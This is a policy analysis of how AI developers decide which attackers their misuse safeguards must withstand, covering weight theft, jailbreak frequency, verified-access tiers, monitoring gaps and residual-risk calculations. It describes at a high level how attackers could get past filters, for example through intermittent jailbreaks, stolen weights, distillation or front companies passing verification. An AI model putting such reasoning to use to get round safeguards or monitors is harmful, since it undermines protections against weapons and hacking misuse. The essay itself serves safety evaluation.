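Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets out the company's voluntary rules for managing catastrophic risks. Version 3.4, which took effect in July, describes the safety argument that any leading developer should be able to make once its models reach certain capabilities. Three of these capabilities raise the question of who might misuse them:

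| What the model can do | Attackers to cover through normal access | Thieves to guard against |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Significantly help make known chemical or biological weapons | Individuals and relatively small teams | Opportunists |
| Replace the rare experts needed to make new ones | Well-resourced, well-staffed teams too | The strongest plausible attackers |
| Automate or greatly speed up research, including AI research | Everyone, including teams backed by the most powerful states | The strongest plausible attackers, plus insiders with full access |

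For known weapons, Anthropic has in mind people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree. For new weapons, it imagines a team with millions of dollars and help from recent PhD graduates of leading universities. Without AI, such a team would have to recruit one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists. The weapons in question could do at least as much harm as COVID-19.

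Anthropic added this higher biological threshold in March 2025 and defined it partly by affiliation, covering models that could substantially help "moderately resourced state programs". The 2026 wording instead describes the attackers by their money and training, so a private group with the same means also counts.

The table shows Anthropic's recommendations for the whole industry, not its own commitments. Anthropic argues that if one developer paused to build stronger protections while others carried on, the world could end up less safe. For new weapons, it commits to applying protections at least as strong as its existing ones to more subjects, and to sharing the most worrying routes to a weapon with policymakers.

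Anthropic's main safety policy has no threshold for hacking. In *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the company's August assessment, Zvi Mowshowitz finds it "odd, even now" to leave hacking out of the core threats, although he understands the argument that it is not catastrophic enough on its own. Anthropic does restrict the use of its models for hacking in other ways. But the policy does not say which attackers a developer should be able to stop in this domain, which has the best evidence of misuse by states.

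OpenAI also describes attackers more fully for biology than for hacking. Under its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model reaches the "High" level if it meaningfully helps novices make known biological or chemical threats. The "Critical" level includes helping experts develop highly dangerous new ones. For hacking, OpenAI describes what the model can do, such as automating attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, but not who would be using it. OpenAI (2026) confirmed in May that this framework was still the foundation of its approach. The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* follows the same pattern. Its threshold for biological and similar weapons concerns people with low to medium resources, while its threshold for cyberattacks does not specify an attacker.

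Developers have good reason to define a hacking threshold by what the model can do, because the user's skill hardly matters if the model can break into a company by itself. But they still have to decide separately how persistent and well-funded an attacker their safeguards should withstand.

### Why theft needs its own exclusions

People who misuse a model through normal access have to get past its filters, and the developer can watch what they do. People who steal the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, can run it without filters or monitoring. A developer may therefore have good reason to exclude a class of actors from its argument about one of these routes but not the other.

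In May 2025 Anthropic narrowed the list of thieves its security was meant to stop. It had already excluded highly sophisticated insiders working for a state, and it now excluded all sophisticated insiders and all insiders whom a state had compromised. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report also excluded state-backed outside attackers. According to Mowshowitz, states were still out of scope in August, when Anthropic had an internal model somewhat more capable than anything it had released. He thinks excluding states is no longer good enough, because the theft of that model would be extremely bad.

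Excluding theft from a misuse safety argument has to be reasonable in every domain where the model is dangerous. In 2025, Anthropic reasoned that the biological danger came from large numbers of people using a model without safeguards, and that a jailbreak (a way of wording requests that gets past the safeguards) was more likely to cause this than a theft. That is sensible for novices, since a student who can't grow cells is unlikely to break into Anthropic. But someone who steals the weights can use them for anything the model can do, including hacking. Anthropic's explanation for excluding insiders covers biology and AI research but not hacking, which is probably what a state's intelligence service would want a stolen model for.

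Theft can also undermine an argument about novices. If a state stole a model and the copy leaked, novices would get it without filters, however well those filters had performed in tests. In February, Anthropic judged this unlikely, partly because the thief would have to make the model generally available without Anthropic noticing and shutting it down. That seems too reassuring, because Anthropic might get a website taken offline but couldn't recall copies that people had already downloaded. A better reason to think a leak is unlikely is that a government has little to gain from sharing a model it stole.

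### How an assumption about attackers enters a safety case

Clymer and colleagues' argument rests on how long the safeguards delay an attacker. The same delay can mean very different things for different attackers.

Suppose testers need 400 hours to get a full set of dangerous answers. A lone attacker who can spare 20 hours a week would need 20 weeks, and might well give up. Ten people working 40 hours a week could finish in one week if they could divide the work. At $50 an hour, the work would cost $20,000, which is two-thirds of the budget of someone with $30,000 but trivial for a government programme. The spending limit in Clymer and colleagues' argument therefore excludes the attackers whom the measured delay would hinder least.

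The choice of test questions also depends on the attacker. If the questions cover only known routes to a weapon, the safeguards could block every question and still miss a specialist working on something new, as happened with some of the scientists Anthropic investigated.

Anthropic made a related assumption in February that a non-expert's project would take months and require dozens of questions over weeks. It therefore worried most about jailbreaks that work on nearly every question and leave the model as capable as before. It had earlier predicted that widely known jailbreaks of this kind would be available on at most one day in every five to ten. It had not learned of any in more than six months, though it took longer than it had hoped to fix the ones its paid testers found.

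A jailbreak that is available only on some days would be of limited use to an attacker who needs help every day for two months, but someone who needs only one answer could wait for it. If a good jailbreak were available on one day in ten, independently of other days, the chance of having one on at least one day in a month would be about 96%. Anthropic acknowledges that it would be less confident in its safeguards if short conversations could help an attacker a lot, though its filters are also meant to block those.

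Mowshowitz thinks an attacker could plausibly have only one or a few obstacles left, and that a single conversation could remove them. This is much more likely for a trained scientist than for a beginner. Assuming that attackers need sustained help therefore partly means assuming that they are novices, and a developer that wants its safety argument to cover experts would have to drop that assumption.

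### Four rules for choosing exclusions

The simplest rule is to use one exclusion list for every domain. Outsiders can easily check whether a developer has followed it, and the developer can't quietly drop whichever class of actor its safeguards handle worst in each domain. But states make any single list hard to defend. Excluding them everywhere leaves out the groups behind the most damaging AI-assisted espionage on record, while covering them everywhere means arguing that the developer's filters can stop a government's biologists, whose questions may look exactly like medical research. A developer that can't make that argument honestly will be tempted to lower its standard of evidence for every class of actor.

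A separate list for each domain avoids this problem. Governments hack every day but have strong reasons not to start a pandemic, so it makes sense to treat them differently in the two domains. The main weakness of such lists is that attackers' behaviour can change faster than a developer revises its policy. A list from late 2025 that concentrated on state-linked hackers would have looked reasonable, yet by September 2026 criminals and a lone hacktivist were using the same methods. The domains may also be too broad. Anthropic already has to consider different attackers for known and new biological weapons, and a government that is reluctant to release a contagious disease might still poison a dissident.

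A practical advantage of excluding attackers by skill and resources instead of affiliation is that developers can measure how many hours and dollars it takes to defeat their safeguards. They don't have to work out who employs a user, which professional investigators often can't do. This is also close to how Anthropic now defines its biological attackers. But a developer usually can't see a user's skill or budget either, and AI can make up for a lack of both. The hacktivist Anthropic caught ran a month-long campaign on stolen access keys, so a limit on attackers' spending would have been meaningless. Anthropic's study of banned accounts also found only a weak link between attackers' sophistication and the rest of their risk score. Skill is a better basis for exclusions in biology, where someone still has to do the laboratory work.

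The remaining rule is to exclude a class only where AI adds little to what its members already have. In the formula for added risk, this means that AI does not much increase the number of attempts, their chance of success, or the harm from a successful attack. If all three conditions hold, safeguards against that class would prevent very little harm, and the developer can leave it out. Anthropic assumes something like this for known biological weapons. According to Mowshowitz, it presumes in its August report that well-resourced groups could make such weapons anyway, so AI would not help them much.

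Mowshowitz mostly rejects that reasoning. He argues that making a task much easier still matters for people who could already do it, and that Anthropic has partly settled the question by definition, since "well-resourced" almost means "able to do it". He has a point, because a government that might never approve a weapons programme needing 50 people for five years might approve one needing ten people for a year. If AI made that difference, it would increase the number of attempts without giving anyone a new ability.

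This rule also depends on what developers count as already available. Suppose each new model raises an attacker's chance of success by three percentage points over the model before it. A developer that compared each model only with the last could call every increase small, even though the chance would have risen by 15 points after five models. Anthropic avoids this in its threshold for new weapons by comparing its models with a world in which people have only the best AI of 2023. OpenAI similarly uses the tools of 2021 as its baseline for novices.

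A fixed baseline doesn't help if the developer changes how much assistance counts as too much. Anthropic's threshold for new weapons used to cover models that could "significantly help" attackers. Since May 2026, it has covered models that can "functionally substitute" for scarce experts. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that Anthropic thinks its models may give the relevant attackers significant help but do not meet the new threshold. Anthropic says the change tracks the danger better, which is plausible, since nearly any good research assistant gives a scientist significant help. But a model can now help a well-funded weapons team considerably without triggering the stronger protections.

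Despite these difficulties, the amount AI adds to attackers' abilities is the best test of whether a developer can safely exclude a class of attacker, because it is the only one of the four rules based on the risk itself. Developers should apply it separately to each domain, and to known and new weapons within biology, then describe the excluded attackers by skill and resources so that others can test the claim. In hacking, it is hard to identify a major class that would qualify for exclusion at the end of 2026. State-linked groups can pursue more targets than before, and criminals and lone operators have gained labour they could not afford to hire. In biology, an established state programme might qualify for known weapons, but the case for excluding it is much weaker for new ones.

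Attackers whom a developer excludes only because it can't stop them still belong in its estimate of residual risk.

### What remains when safeguards work

Suppose that before safeguards, AI adds 100 units of risk in each domain. In hacking, states account for 60 units and everyone else for 40. In biology, states account for 20 and everyone else for 80. A developer excludes states from its argument and builds safeguards that cut the risk from everyone else by 90% but don't reduce the risk from states. All these numbers are invented, because existing records aren't enough to estimate real ones.

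| | Hacking | Biology |
| --- | --- | --- |
| State risk before safeguards | 60 | 20 |
| Other risk before safeguards | 40 | 80 |
| State risk after safeguards | 60 | 20 |
| Other risk after safeguards | 4 | 8 |
| Total after safeguards | 64 | 28 |
| States' share of what remains | 94% | 71% |

The safeguards are equally effective in both domains, but they remove 72% of the risk in biology and only 36% in hacking, so concentrating on novices and other non-state attackers makes much more sense in biology. States still account for most of the remaining risk in both domains, even though they posed only a fifth of the original risk in biology. A group with a small initial share can therefore account for most of the remaining risk if the safety argument excludes it.

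If the excluded class starts with a share s of the risk, and safeguards cut the rest by a fraction c, its share of what remains is

s / (s + (1 − s) × (1 − c))

If safeguards cut the risk from the attackers they cover by 90%, any excluded class that started with more than about 9% of the total risk will account for more than half of what remains. With a 99% cut, that threshold falls to about 1%. Excluded attackers therefore make up a larger share of the remaining risk as safeguards improve, so the choice of exclusions is worth reviewing after each improvement.

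This also affects what the developer should do next. In the hacking example, perfect filters against everyone except states would remove only four more units, while a measure that made states 10% less dangerous would remove six. In biology, perfecting the filters would remove eight units and the measure against states only two, so improving the filters would still be the better investment if the two cost the same. The class that accounts for most of the residual risk isn't always the best one to spend money on next, because some risks are much harder to reduce than others.

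### Stating the size of an excluded class

A developer that excludes a class of attackers should estimate, even roughly, how much risk that class adds. Anthropic says it will report the absolute risk left after its safeguards, and its reports give each threat a rating such as "low". A rating does not show whether the risk comes mainly from attackers who might get past the filters or from attackers the filters were never meant to stop. Those two situations call for different responses, so it would help to give a risk range for each class.

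The developer should then test how the answer changes if its assumptions are wrong. Here is the total biological risk that remains in the example for different assumptions about states' initial share and the quality of the safeguards:

| States' initial share | Other risk cut by 70% | Cut by 90% | Cut by 99% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 33.5 | 14.5 | 6 |
| 20% | 44 | 28 | 21 |
| 40% | 58 | 46 | 41 |

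A developer with the best safeguards in the table could face a residual risk of 6 to 41 units, depending almost entirely on attackers it excluded. To narrow that range, the developer would need evidence about states rather than more tests of its filters. That evidence might come from trials with trained scientists or from government experts who can see intelligence that companies can't.

Anthropic's August report, as described by Mowshowitz, contains an estimate of this kind for new biological weapons. It puts the chance that each well-resourced threat actor makes a serious attempt at 1 to 10%, the chance that an attempt succeeds at 1 to 10%, and the chance that someone then uses or accidentally releases the weapon within a decade at 5 to 20%. Multiplying these gives a chance between 1 in 200,000 and 1 in 500 for each actor, a 400-fold range. For ten such actors, the chance is between about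 1 in 20,000 and 1 in 50 per decade, which matches the range Mowshowitz reports.

He thinks the estimated chance of an attempt is too low for large countries that believe they could succeed, given how many have tried in the past. If that chance were 50% instead of 10%, the upper estimate for ten actors would rise from about 1 in 50 to about 1 in 10 per decade. Readers can dispute the estimate only because Anthropic published its figures rather than simply declaring state programmes out of scope.

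### Verifying users before giving them advanced access

Developers can reduce the risk from some attackers they can't filter out by checking who users are before offering them the most dangerous capabilities. In April 2026 Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from commercial release and offered it for defensive work through Project Glasswing, as Chmura (2026) describes in *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk*. By November it had adopted a less restrictive arrangement, with two versions of the same model, which it announced in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology. Organisations in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos.

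This split calls for two safety arguments about one model. For Fable, Anthropic has to show that the filters work against people it knows almost nothing about. For Mythos, it has to show that its checks keep out dangerous applicants and that only approved users have access to the accounts. The two arguments can have different exclusions, because a novice with no employer is a central concern for Fable but has little chance of getting Mythos. A state's front company can submit a plausible application, which makes it a central concern for Mythos. A developer that excluded states from the safety argument for a product that requires verification would leave out the attackers most likely to pass it.

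Verified access also helps legitimate users, who can avoid filters designed for unverified users. Its security benefit is harder to judge. Anthropic found no misuse of Fable or Mythos models between December 2025 and August 2026 except for one case of illicit distillation, in which someone used a model's answers to train another model. That is encouraging, but the period ended before the November release, and investigators are most likely to miss attackers who pass as legitimate customers. The distillation case also matters because a copied model may have some of the original's dangerous abilities without its user checks.

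Exemptions get riskier as more people receive them. By February 2026 Anthropic had agreed to exempt up to 10,000 people at one large life sciences company from its biological filters, along with a few hundred users elsewhere. Suppose each of 10,000 exempt users had a one in 10,000 chance per year of misusing the model or losing their access key to someone who would. The chance of at least one failure in a year would be about 63%. Anthropic has reduced this problem by exempting individual employees who need it instead of whole organisations, and it watches for leaked keys. It also offers models without the filters on secret US government networks to users with security clearances, and there could be a very large number of these users. Clearance is a much stricter check than most companies could carry out, but it tests loyalty to one government, and other governments have recruited cleared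 officials before.

Verification also fails if people can reach an unfiltered model another way. The Next Web reports that from May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's biological filters did not run on the platforms where contractors rated and tested its models. Roughly 50,000 people had access and produced about 133 million exchanges. Outside vendors had vetted them, but many of those vendors could not have screened out even the least capable attackers in Anthropic's biological threat models. Anthropic later searched the conversations and found no clearly concerning misuse. But its February report had not covered these platforms, so Anthropic revised that report's rating for known weapons from "very low" to "low".

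Anthropic's stated priority was to stop novices, but for 11 months any novice who got a job with a vendor could have used the models without the biological filters. This gap did not come from a poor choice of exclusions. Developers writing a safety argument should therefore list every route to the model, including those for contractors and staff, and check that their assumptions about attackers hold for each one.

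### Monitoring accounts and relying on governments

Monitoring is most useful against attackers who get past the filters, since it can reveal a pattern across many innocent-looking requests. But it must keep running when the filters fail. On the contractor platforms, the setting that turned off the filters also turned off the logging that would have sent conversations for review, so Anthropic had to go back to the raw transcripts months later. Developers should build the two systems so that no single mistake can disable both.

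Monitoring also works better against hacking than against biological misuse. A developer that notices a break-in can ban the account and warn the victim while the attack is under way. The scientist who got a complete grant application from Claude in an hour already had what they wanted by the time anyone investigated. For research like this, checks before access do more good than bans afterwards, although monitoring can still reveal that a group is returning for more help. In February Anthropic said it had scaled back one form of monitoring, analyzing conversations afterwards for jailbreaks, because the results had not led to enough useful action.

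Developers have to leave some of the work of preventing misuse to governments. A company can't send inspectors into a foreign laboratory or threaten another country with sanctions, and it rarely knows as much about a weapons programme as an intelligence service does. Anthropic plans to recommend ways for policymakers to detect and respond early to the most worrying biological threats. It could also tell them which classes of attacker its safeguards don't cover and how large it thinks the remaining risk is, so that officials know what they are expected to handle.

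Some governments run the hacking groups and laboratories that developers worry about, and most would rather restrict their rivals than themselves. Anthropic recommends that developers design their security against the strongest plausible attackers who are not subject to credible rules. A developer could therefore exclude a state from its safety argument if the state accepted such rules and others could check that it obeyed them. The biological weapons treaty has no inspectors, and no treaty bans spying by hacking, so few states could qualify yet. Until they can, a developer that relies on governments should subtract from its risk estimate only the reduction that specific measures already achieve.
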